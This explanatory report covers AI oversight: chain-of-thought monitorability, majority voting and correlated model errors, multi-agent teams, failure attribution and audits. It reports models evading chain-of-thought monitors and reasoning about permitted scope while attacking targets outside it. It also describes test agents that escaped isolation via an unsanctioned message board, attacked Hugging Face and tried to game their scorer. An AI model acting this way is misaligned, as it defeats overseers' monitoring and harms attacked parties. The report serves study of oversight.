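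Most of the gap came from shorter chains, some of which were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in several tests, but not in all of them. In a test on health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers while the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason. Far less capable models showed the same kind of biased reasoning in 2023. Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the final answers did better with Astra on this test.

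OpenAI adds that much of the evidence on evading monitors comes from tests in which Astra was told to evade them, and that Astra followed safety restrictions more often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so a task that requires long written reasoning should still leave traces of that reasoning in the text. But fewer tasks now require it. OpenAI cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggesting that the length of task Astra can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

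The causes are only partly known. The March study found that reinforcement learning made models much worse at controlling their reasoning, but Astra got better at it during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise Astra's chains of thought directly, and it doesn't attribute the change in control to Astra's architecture. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that better text prediction and some architectural changes help models reason without writing the steps down, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over their reasoning. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

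GPT-6 Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its internal representation through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until the reasoning is completely opaque. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

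### When more text misleads the monitor

Giving a monitor the reasoning along with the actions usually helps. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions. Exame reports an exception in a test by AISI, in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of simulated security violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's report does not give the number of records or explain the result. A plausible rationale may have persuaded the monitor, or the two models may tend to miss the same problems because they are closely related.

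AISI's other simulations show that reassuring text can accompany bad behaviour. In cybersecurity tasks chosen because they were likely to lead Astra to exceed its permitted scope, its reasoning addressed that scope every time, but Astra still often attacked targets outside it. A monitor that treated attention to the rules as a sign of compliance would have passed many of these runs.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards the model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. The reward involves no monitor, so the model has no direct incentive to fool one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for example through training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. An informative chain can still be incomplete.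 For example, opening with "I will refuse this loan" makes the output easy to predict without explaining the refusal.

### Factored decomposition with current models

No one appears to have published a repeat of Radhakrishnan and colleagues' factored test on a recent reasoning model. Liu and colleagues still list question decomposition as a way to improve faithfulness, but its benefit for a model like Astra is unknown.

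Separate contexts should still provide protection, because the developer controls what each copy receives, whether or not the model is honest. A model that writes whatever it is asked to write might word a subquestion to hint at the desired answer, but an inspector can read the subquestion, and the copy receives no other information about the case.

The final answer may now depend less on the sub-answers. A model that can solve harder problems without writing anything is more likely to have its own answer before it reads the sub-answers, and it could then ignore them. Researchers could detect this with a truncation test, in which they withhold the sub-answers and measure how often the final answer stays the same. If it rarely changed, the developer could give the last model only the sub-answers, as with the bank's letter-writing model, but the decision would then miss anything the sub-answers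 left out.

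## Are many models more reliable than one?

A wrong sub-answer can make a factored decision wrong, and a person who reads the sub-answers may not notice the error. One precaution is to ask several models each question, or ask the same model several times, and accept the majority answer. For example, the bank could have five copies of its reader model extract an applicant's contract length and use the figure that most of them give. The gain in reliability depends on how often each copy is right and whether the copies make mistakes on the same files.

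### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. Suppose that an odd number of voters, n, choose between two answers, that each voter is right with probability p, and that the voters make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right with probability

P(n) = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^{n−j}, summed over every j greater than n/2

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick the j voters who are right. If three chatbots each answer a yes-or-no tax question correctly 80% of the time, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Five chatbots reach 94.2% and eleven reach 98.8%. As long as p is above one half, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

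When each chatbot is right less than half the time, the same arithmetic makes a majority vote less accurate than a single chatbot. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of eleven only about 25%.

The theorem also fails without independence. Suppose each chatbot is still right 80% of the time overall, but they all get the same 10% of questions wrong, perhaps because they learned the same outdated tax rule. On the other questions, each is right about 89% of the time. A majority of three is then right 87% of the time, and adding more chatbots cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 90%.

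### Average error and disagreement

Models can also average numbers, and here there is an exact formula that doesn't need independence. If n models give estimates f_i with average f̄, and the true value is y, then

(f̄ − y)² = (1/n) Σ (f_i − y)² − (1/n) Σ (f_i − f̄)²

The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the members' average squared error minus their disagreement, which is the average squared distance of their estimates from the group's average. Suppose three models value a house worth 200,000 dollars at 195,000, 205,000 and 230,000. In thousands of dollars, their average squared error is about 317 and their disagreement is about 217. The difference is 100, which is the squared error of the group's average estimate, since 210,000 is off by 10 thousand.

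The squared error of the averaged prediction can therefore never exceed the models' average squared error. The averaged prediction can still be worse than the best model's prediction, and it is in this example, since two of the three models missed by only 5,000 dollars. If all three had predicted 230,000 dollars, there would have been no disagreement to subtract, and averaging would not have reduced the error.

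More models help less when their errors are correlated. If each model's error averages zero and has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the group's error is

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding models shrinks only the second term. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of models leaves half the original variance.

The accuracy of a vote has no equally simple formula, because models that disagree can outvote right answers as well as wrong ones. Three models that are each right on 6 of 10 yes-or-no questions can produce a majority that is right on as few as 4 or as many as 9. The majority is right on only 4 when all three models are right on the same 4 questions and just one is right on each of the other 6. It is right on 9 when exactly two models are right on each of those 9 questions.

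### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models that tried to write out a whole solution had usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more.

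Their system, MAKER, works as follows:

- Each call to a language model makes one move. The call receives a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The next step starts from that position.
- Several calls attempt the same step, and sampling continues until one answer has k more votes than any other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly.
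- The system discards answers that run too long or break the required format, and samples again.

To find how often the vote picks the right answer, suppose that each call gives the right answer with probability p and that every wrong call gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so the right answer wins with probability

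1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, voting selects the wrong answer in about one step in 970,000. Over the whole puzzle, the expected number of errors is roughly one, and the chance of a perfect run is about 34%, compared with practically zero without voting. With k = 4, the error rate falls to about one step in 96 million, and the chance of a perfect run rises to about 99%. Each extra vote in the required lead cuts the error rate by a factor of about 99, so a task with a hundred times as many steps needs a lead only one vote larger for roughly the same chance of a perfect run.

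The method works best when each call does as little as possible. At the same accuracy per move, a call that made 100 moves would get them all right 37% of the time, and a call that made 1,000 would do so about once in 23,000 attempts. Voting could still pick out the right sequence, because long wrong sequences rarely match each other, but it would take an enormous number of calls. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost of the calls grows exponentially with the number of steps per call. With one step per call, the cost grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

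The researchers ran MAKER on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, because it had the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models they compared. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b would have been cheaper, but the outside service that ran it was less reliable than OpenAI's own. Several larger reasoning models made errors at similar rates on single steps and would have cost thousands of dollars more. Among answers of ordinary length, GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was on the order of 1 in 1,000, low enough to accept an answer once it led by three votes. MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error. Nearly all the steps needed only the first few votes, so the difficult ones added little to the total cost.

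The researchers divided the task into steps and supplied the strategy themselves. They prompted each call to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that did not involve it. Each call therefore had to follow a rule accurately but did not have to plan. Meyerson and colleagues chose this design to separate carrying out a plan from inventing one, and they acknowledge that an ordinary computer program can solve the puzzle.

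In a preliminary experiment, the model also proposed the decomposition. Agents split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, other agents voted on the proposed splits, and the process repeated down to a fixed depth. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. But unlike the choice between a tram and a bus network, multiplication can be split in known ways and has answers that anyone can check.

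An inspector could easily find a wrong move in a MAKER run because every step has its own input, votes and output. Meyerson and colleagues also argue that small steps make control easier, because each call sees little of the task and separate copies have less opportunity to collude. But copies of a model with the same bias can make the same error without colluding. For example, if a bank split its loan decisions this way, five copies that all favoured formal writing could vote unanimously for a biased result.

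### Steps on which the wrong answer is likelier

Repeated calls to one model are only partly independent. Each call samples its words at random, but all the calls use the same weights and nearly the same prompt. If the model tends to misread a particular arrangement of disks, every call tends to misread it. Meyerson and colleagues therefore require that the right answer be likely at every step and that no wrong answer be more likely.

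Suppose that on 1 step in 1,000, the model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. The 20-disk puzzle would contain about 1,049 such steps. On each of them, the right answer wins the vote 23% of the time when k is 3, 16% when k is 4 and less than 2% when k is 10. More voting lowers accuracy on these steps because it makes the likelier answer more certain to win. The chance of a perfect run is practically zero at any k. Yet if the model were right 99% of the time on all the other steps, its average accuracy would still be 98.9%, so the problem would barely show in the average.

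MAKER came closest to this problem at step 10,241, which took 18 votes to settle. The prompt listed each peg's disks from bottom to top. Some calls read one list from the wrong end, treated disk 14, rather than disk 2, as the top disk, and illegally moved disk 13 onto that peg. These calls recorded the resulting position in two different ways, so MAKER counted the same mistake as two competing answers, which may have helped the right answer win.

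Discarding suspect answers addresses part of the problem. The error rate rose to roughly 10% for answers longer than about 700 tokens, often because the model had become confused and was arguing in circles. The team had first used a program to repair badly formatted answers. When they checked the first two votes on every step, they found that both votes were wrong much more often among the repaired answers than they would have been if the errors were independent. Discarding badly formatted answers instead of repairing them removed some of these shared mistakes. It would not catch short, well-formatted answers that were wrong for the same reason every time.

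Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested for shared errors by running the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps. No step was wrong in both runs. This is good evidence against many misleading steps but not against a few. If 1 step in 10,000 misled the model, the full puzzle would contain about 105 such steps, and a random sample of 10,000 steps would have a 37% chance of including none.

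The difficult steps also vary from task to task. *LEAD* (2026) sampled 25 or 50 answers for each step of two puzzles. In the Towers of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini model mostly failed by choosing the wrong move. In Checkers Jumping, where two groups of counters change places, it mostly failed to record the new position correctly after choosing a move. This is partly because each disk in the Towers of Hanoi has its own number, which makes the position easier to update. Developers who use voting may therefore gain more from rewriting the description of a hard step than from collecting more votes on it.

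The bank can't expect uniform steps like these. Five readings of a clear payslip would correct an occasional error, but if the reader model misreads scanned foreign payslips, all five readings will usually contain the same error. The bank would see a unanimous vote and might trust the wrong figure more than it would have trusted a single reading.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

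If copies of one model share its weaknesses, it seems natural to ask models from different companies instead. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' mistakes differ by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

One collection held answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four choices each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong choices at random. The other collection held answers from 349 openly available models to 12,032 questions, most of which had ten choices. Agreement there averaged 42.3%, compared with 12.7% expected by chance.

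Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more than others. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim, Garg and colleagues controlled for company and, where known, architecture and size. In the collection of 71 models, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to agreement, while a one-standard-deviation rise in either model's accuracy added more than 5. Buying models from separate companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

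This measure covers only the cases where two models are both wrong, not how often those cases occur. It matters most when models vote among several answers, because a few correct votes can beat scattered mistakes but lose to matching ones. Some of the agreement may come from errors in the answer key. If the key marks the wrong choice as correct, two models that give the true answer are counted as sharing a mistake. This would affect the most accurate models most, because they make fewer real mistakes.

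The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own on 450 pairs of a résumé and a job. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their deviations from the human ratings was about 0.65. By the variance formula, averaging ten models with that correlation would help about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones, and averaging any number of them would help less than averaging two independent ones. The true correlation may be lower, because subtracting the same human rating from both models' ratings makes their deviations look more alike whenever the human rating is wrong.

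*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a measure that also accounts for the probabilities models assign to each answer, and likewise concluded that more capable models make more similar mistakes. It also found that models judging other models favour those similar to themselves.

Kim, Garg and colleagues showed a simple way this can happen by grading other models against one model's answers. The judge overrated most weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and the effect was often largest for models from the same company. It underrated stronger models because it marked their right answers wrong when its own answer was incorrect. A company that uses one model to check another should therefore measure how often that judge misses that model's errors, using cases where people know the answers. GPT-6.2 Astra's poor record at spotting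 violations by GPT-6 Astra may be an example of this.

Shared judgements also affect the people being judged. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of that exclusion is legitimate, since all the firms were filling the same job and good judges should agree that some people don't suit it. But an applicant rejected by one firm because of a model's mistake can't rely on the next firm's model to correct it.

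### When a team beats a single agent

In MAKER, the copies attempting a step never communicate, but the members of an agent team usually do. The jury theorem is therefore a poor guide to such teams, because an agent that reads another agent's confident mistake may adopt it. For this reason, *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), which treats MAKER's voting as a form of redundancy, leaves debate among agents out of its main theory.

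Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made the most systematic comparison of teams with single agents. They combined nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five arrangements and six sets of tasks, for 260 configurations in all. Every arrangement had the same tools, the same prompts and the same total allowance for reasoning. Besides a single agent, they tested:

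- independent teams, whose members worked separately and whose outputs a program joined together without comparing them or taking a vote;
- centralised teams, in which an orchestrator handed out the work and checked the results;
- decentralised teams, whose members discussed the task with one another until they reached a consensus;
- hybrid teams, which had an orchestrator but also let members exchange messages directly.

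The table gives the average success rate of a single agent and how much two of the team structures changed it, as a percentage of that rate.

| Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
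| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Decentralised teams did best on web research and office tasks, where they raised success rates to 34.7% and 66.4% respectively. Averaged over all tasks and structures, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but this average is useless for deciding whether to use a team on a particular task.

The researchers explain the extremes by whether the work divides naturally. A financial analyst's question might need news, company filings and an estimate of the effect on operations. Three agents can research these at the same time, and an orchestrator can combine their findings. A single agent had to explore them one after another, often in too little depth. In the Minecraft tasks, each action depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team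 assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to craft the wall. The first two agents added messages but no useful information.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. It fits the software results, and it held in 15 of 16 combinations of models and tasks from the software and command-line tests. Office tasks were an exception, as decentralised teams helped slightly even though a single agent scored 62.9%. The statistical effect behind the threshold also became uncertain once the researchers accounted for having only six sets of tasks. The models tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025 or earlier. If the rule holds, newer models should need a team for fewer of these tasks, though people will also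 give them harder ones.

Their statistical model picked the best arrangement for 87% of configurations it had not seen, but it explained only 37% of the variation in success. A simpler version that used only the AI model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%. Their measurements of messages, overhead and error spread therefore added little to the prediction of success.

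### How errors spread in a team

The study analysed the text the agents produced to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. By this measure, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The first figure does not mean that an independent team was wrong 17 times as often as one agent.

The effect on results was much smaller. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53.4% failure rate of single agents. The researchers also found that their measure of error amplification did not by itself predict a system's success after accounting for their other measures. "17 times the errors" would be a misleading summary, but the ranking still makes sense because an orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer.

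The independent teams are also a poor test of voting. Their outputs went into the final answer side by side, so correct agents could not outvote a mistaken one. MAKER also ran its copies separately, but it compared their answers at every step. The independent teams' poor result shows that running several agents without checking them against each other is wasteful, but it is not evidence against the jury theorem.

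Combining different models did not reliably help. In a small set of tests on web research, decentralised mixed teams scored 2 percentage points higher than the best comparable team of identical models, and the researchers attribute most of this gain to the stronger model in the mix. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower. This is not surprising, because models share many mistakes and a weaker member raises the average error. Which model fills which role may still matter, because a weaker orchestrator with stronger workers did better than the reverse in all three companies' model families.

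### What the extra agents cost

A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns per task, compared with 11.4 for independent teams, 26.1 for decentralised teams, 27.7 for centralised teams and 44.3 for hybrid teams. Kim, Gu and colleagues gave teams no larger allowance than a single agent, so each member had less room for its own reasoning, and messages used up part of that. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and the researchers' fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten.

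Companies don't have to keep the allowance fixed. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent plans a search, gives parts of it to subagents that work in parallel, and combines what they find. A team led by Claude Opus 4, with smaller Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test of research questions. One task was to list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by dividing up the companies, while the single agent ran its searches one at a time and failed.

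By Anthropic's count, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a team costs nearly four times as much as one agent. Much of the team's advantage may come from the extra computation. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. When Kim, Gu and colleagues held the token budget fixed on a related test, the best team structure improved on a single agent by only 9.2%. The two tests differ too much to show exactly how much the extra tokens help, but the results suggest that a buyer should compare a team with a single agent that has the same budget.

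Dividing the tokens among several agents is still useful because each subagent has its own context window, so the team can read more material than one agent could hold at once, and read it in parallel. Anthropic reports that running subagents and their tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. It considers teams a bad fit for work where every agent needs the same context or depends heavily on the others, which includes most programming. It also found a larger performance gain from upgrading Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 than from doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget, so waiting for a better model may sometimes be cheaper than adding agents.

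Anthropic's testers found an error that voting can't fix, because every subagent made it. The early agents consistently chose websites designed to rank highly in search results over more authoritative sources, such as academic papers. Ten subagents would therefore have returned poor sources that seemed to confirm one another. People noticed the problem by reading the results, and the developers corrected it by adding advice on source quality to the prompts.

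### How many agents are enough?

The best team size depends on the model and the task. On web research, Kim, Gu and colleagues tried teams of up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model, did best with seven agents and got worse with more. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, centralised teams gained little beyond five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in teams building web applications, each agent used the fewest tokens when there were about eight, although the team's total token use rose with every agent added.

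NTT Research's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* (2026) reports that accuracy peaked at about 16 agents in an experiment run with Harvard's Center for Brain Science. In the Flag Game, each agent sees a small, random piece of a hidden flag, and the group has to identify its country. Larger groups were less accurate and could split into camps that interpreted the same evidence differently. Teams that mixed different models did better than teams using a single model, whereas most mixed teams in the web research tests did not. Clear instructions from people mattered more than adding agents. The game is far simpler than office work, so the peak of 16 is unlikely to apply there.

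*Flag Game* (2026), a paper on the experiment, notes that taking separate samples and voting can keep improving with more agents even when teams that talk do not. This requires each voter to have enough evidence to choose the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Many agents in the Flag Game don't have that much evidence. Suppose the flag is Austria's, which has a white stripe between two red ones. An agent that sees red above white might reasonably vote for Indonesia, and one that sees white above red for Poland. Adding more such votes would still not produce Austria. The agents have to communicate to combine what they saw, and in doing so they risk persuading one another of something false.

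## When a system of many agents fails, can anyone find out why?

When agents persuade one another of something false, an inspector can often see how it happened. If one agent in the Flag Game convinces the others that an Austrian flag is Polish, the log contains its message, the replies and the final vote. A single model that makes the same mistake leaves at most a chain of thought. A message log records the sender and text of each step, as an audit trail would, but it omits much of what an inspector needs.

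### What a message log leaves out

Suppose the bank replaces its chain of three loan models with three agents that exchange messages and share a folder. The reader agent saves a table that gives the contract length as 8 months instead of 18, and sends the message "Table finished". The scorer agent opens the table and replies "High risk". The third agent drafts a refusal, and no message in the log looks wrong.

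The log does not record why the reader agent entered 8 months. The agent may have misread a scan or guessed a missing value. The log also does not contain the table, so if the agent later corrects the entry, the inspector will find a correct table and a refusal that does not follow from it. To explain the refusal, the inspector needs every version of the table and a record of which version the scorer opened.

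The scorer and the writer both handled their input properly, but that input contained a fault from the reader. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) warns that audits which treat a run as one linear transcript tend to blame the last agent that worked on the answer. It adds that many failures come from the handover between agents, for instance when formats don't match. Someone who checks only the output can't tell whether an agent reasoned badly or received corrupted input.

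Some failures happen because an agent doesn't send a message it needed to send. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep a private context. Its list of failures includes "undiscovered capability", which has no counterpart in the best-known earlier classification. For example, if an agent never learns that another could have checked the contract length, it won't ask, and the log will have no entry for the missed request.

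### Fourteen ways to fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, produced that earlier classification. Six experts read 150 traces, which are records of complete runs, and developed categories from what they found. The result was 14 types of failure in three classes. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces to see whether they would apply the categories in the same way. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

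κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often two annotators agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. The annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, the value two people would get if they agreed 94% of the time and would agree half the time by chance. A language model that labelled traces automatically reached 0.77 against the human labels. The full collection has 1,642 traces.

| Class of failure | Examples | Share of failures |
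|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | Agents disobey the task, repeat finished steps or don't know when to stop | 44.2% |
| Coordination between agents | Agents ignore one another, withhold information or act against their own reasoning | 32.4% |
| Verification | Agents stop too early, or check the result badly or not at all | 23.5% |

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports shares of 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% from an earlier version of the study. These differ somewhat from the later shares, but the order of the classes is the same.

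The agreement is high, but it is based on a small sample of 15 traces and covers only the kind of failure, not its cause. For example, an agent might repeat a step because its instructions were vague or because it lost part of the conversation. Some of these failures, such as stopping too early, can also happen to a single agent, so the shares don't show how many failures result from agents working together.

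The classification also fits some systems better than others. Cemri and colleagues studied teams with a shared orchestrator and workspace. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, several of its 14 failure types, including step repetition, don't arise when each agent holds its own context. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined 3,211 failed runs and allowed more than one label per run, because a failure can have several interacting causes.

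### Naming the agent and the step

To repair a system, its developers need to know which agent went wrong and when. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error by what would have happened without it:

Δ(i, t) = 1 if the run failed but would have succeeded had agent i acted correctly at step t, and 0 otherwise

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause. In the loan example, that is the reader agent's wrong entry, even though the scorer and the writer could have caught it.

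Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that had tried to answer practical questions, often by searching the web. Three experts read the logs and marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, which took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled those by discussion. The final labels therefore depend on uncertain judgements about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

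The researchers then gave the same job to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. It read the whole log at once, went through it one step at a time, or repeatedly narrowed the log to the half that seemed to contain the error. The table shows the published results averaged over automatically generated and hand-built systems, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
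|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| Repeated halving | 40.5 | 13.6 |
| One step at a time | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| Random guess | 20.6 | 11.6 |

The model was much better than chance at identifying the agent responsible for a failure, but barely better than chance at identifying the step where it occurred. Reading the whole log helps identify the agent, probably because the model can compare what different agents did, but it also makes a single bad step harder to find.

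On the hand-built system, a combined method first used the whole log to identify the agent at fault, then searched only that agent's steps. This raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 7.9% to 12.3% but used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the log once. Reading the log once gave an answer within five steps of the right one 43% of the time. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, two early reasoning models, did not consistently do better than GPT-4o.

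The results were more useful when combined over many failures. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of failure in the hand-built system. That helps a developer decide which agent to improve, but it doesn't help an applicant find out why the bank refused a particular loan.

### What later methods add

Several methods from 2026, including *DCFA*, borrow ideas from causal analysis. Huang and colleagues' method, DAAN, builds a graph of which agent influenced which and looks for the origin of the fault there instead of in the order of the messages. They report that it finds the root cause 70% of the time, compared with 54% to 63% for standard methods, and uses 60% fewer tokens. Even if their figures hold up, about 30% of the diagnoses would still be wrong.

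Some of the remaining error may come from assuming that each failure has one correct explanation. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that accepts several points of view on the same failure, because experts can reasonably disagree about it. In the loan example, one expert might blame the reader agent for the wrong entry and another might blame the designer for giving nobody the job of checking it, since fixing either problem would have prevented the refusal.

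*Repair or Resample?* (2026) offers another set of cases for testing such methods. The researchers ran 200 web tasks once on each of three agent frameworks and collected 536 confirmed failures from the 600 runs. They labeled each failure by where it occurred, allowing more than one label per failure.

An inspector can test a diagnosis by correcting the suspected step and running the system again, as the bank could with its three models. This is harder with agents because they rarely do exactly the same thing twice. If a team of agents succeeds on 30% of fresh attempts, a single success after the correction could easily be luck. If the team succeeds in 40 of 50 runs with the correction and 15 of 50 without it, the inspector has good evidence that the step mattered. But that takes 100 runs for one suspected step, and a rerun is impossible if the agents have already changed something outside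 the system.

### Giving the pieces to separate auditors

The audit can also be factored. In an earlier paper also called *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) split a model's written reasoning into a five-level graph, from the overall goal down to single operations, with links showing which pieces depend on which. Computer programs check pieces such as arithmetic, language models check others, and people check the hardest ones. Each auditor sees only the assigned piece, so that nobody can use the full trace to reconstruct a developer's trade secrets. Auditors commit to their votes before anyone reveals one, and a public ledger records the outcome.

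An example from the group's 2026 paper shows why it helps to check steps as well as results. Two models calculate a stroke-risk score for a 58-year-old patient, and both correctly answer 2. But one of them infers from a blood test that he has high blood pressure, even though the condition is recorded directly in his notes. Only a check of the steps catches this flaw, which could cause the model to miss high blood pressure in a patient with a normal blood test.

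In a study with human auditors, TRUST achieved an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for a centralised human audit. The gain could come from splitting the trace, combining several votes or leaving calculations to programs. Huang and colleagues also tested correctness on 200 samples from a version of MMLU-Pro with labelled reasoning steps. Exam questions have known answers and tidy solutions, unlike a run in which agents browse the web and overwrite one another's files.

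Auditors can work on separate pieces at the same time, which makes the audit faster but doesn't reduce the total work. If three auditors check each of 40 pieces, the audit requires 120 judgements, and it can't finish until enough auditors have voted on every piece.

The votes can also be wrong. In one of the paper's calculations, honest people misjudge a piece 30% of the time and one human auditor in ten is malicious. Each human vote is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and a majority of five is right about 73% of the time if the errors are independent. Combining the verdicts on many pieces makes the overall result more reliable, but it can also hide a fatal mistake. If 39 of 40 equally weighted pieces pass and the last contains the error that ruined the answer, the trace still passes at any threshold below 97.5%. Ought's judges instead rejected a claim if any step failed, so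 they rejected many true claims.

Auditors who see only fragments may also miss a contradiction between two pieces that each look sound.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what investigators can learn about a real, large-scale failure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened in detail, although the investigators had only six days on site.

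OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on computer security tasks, some of which were impossible as set. It meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could get a passing score on impossible tasks. The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating.

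The message board showed that one agent sent hundreds of assignments and that other agents often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that came directly or indirectly from this coordinator.

The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. The investigators could see what an agent knew when it acted by linking each message to the agents that wrote and read it. The messages alone would not have been enough, because they were so terse that the investigators mistook an agent's name, which recurred in them, for a phase of a project until their third visit.

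Their first results also rested on incomplete data. By the second visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Tests showed that this set held only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the board. To check the new set, the team picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more to an agent. They estimate that the final set holds a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

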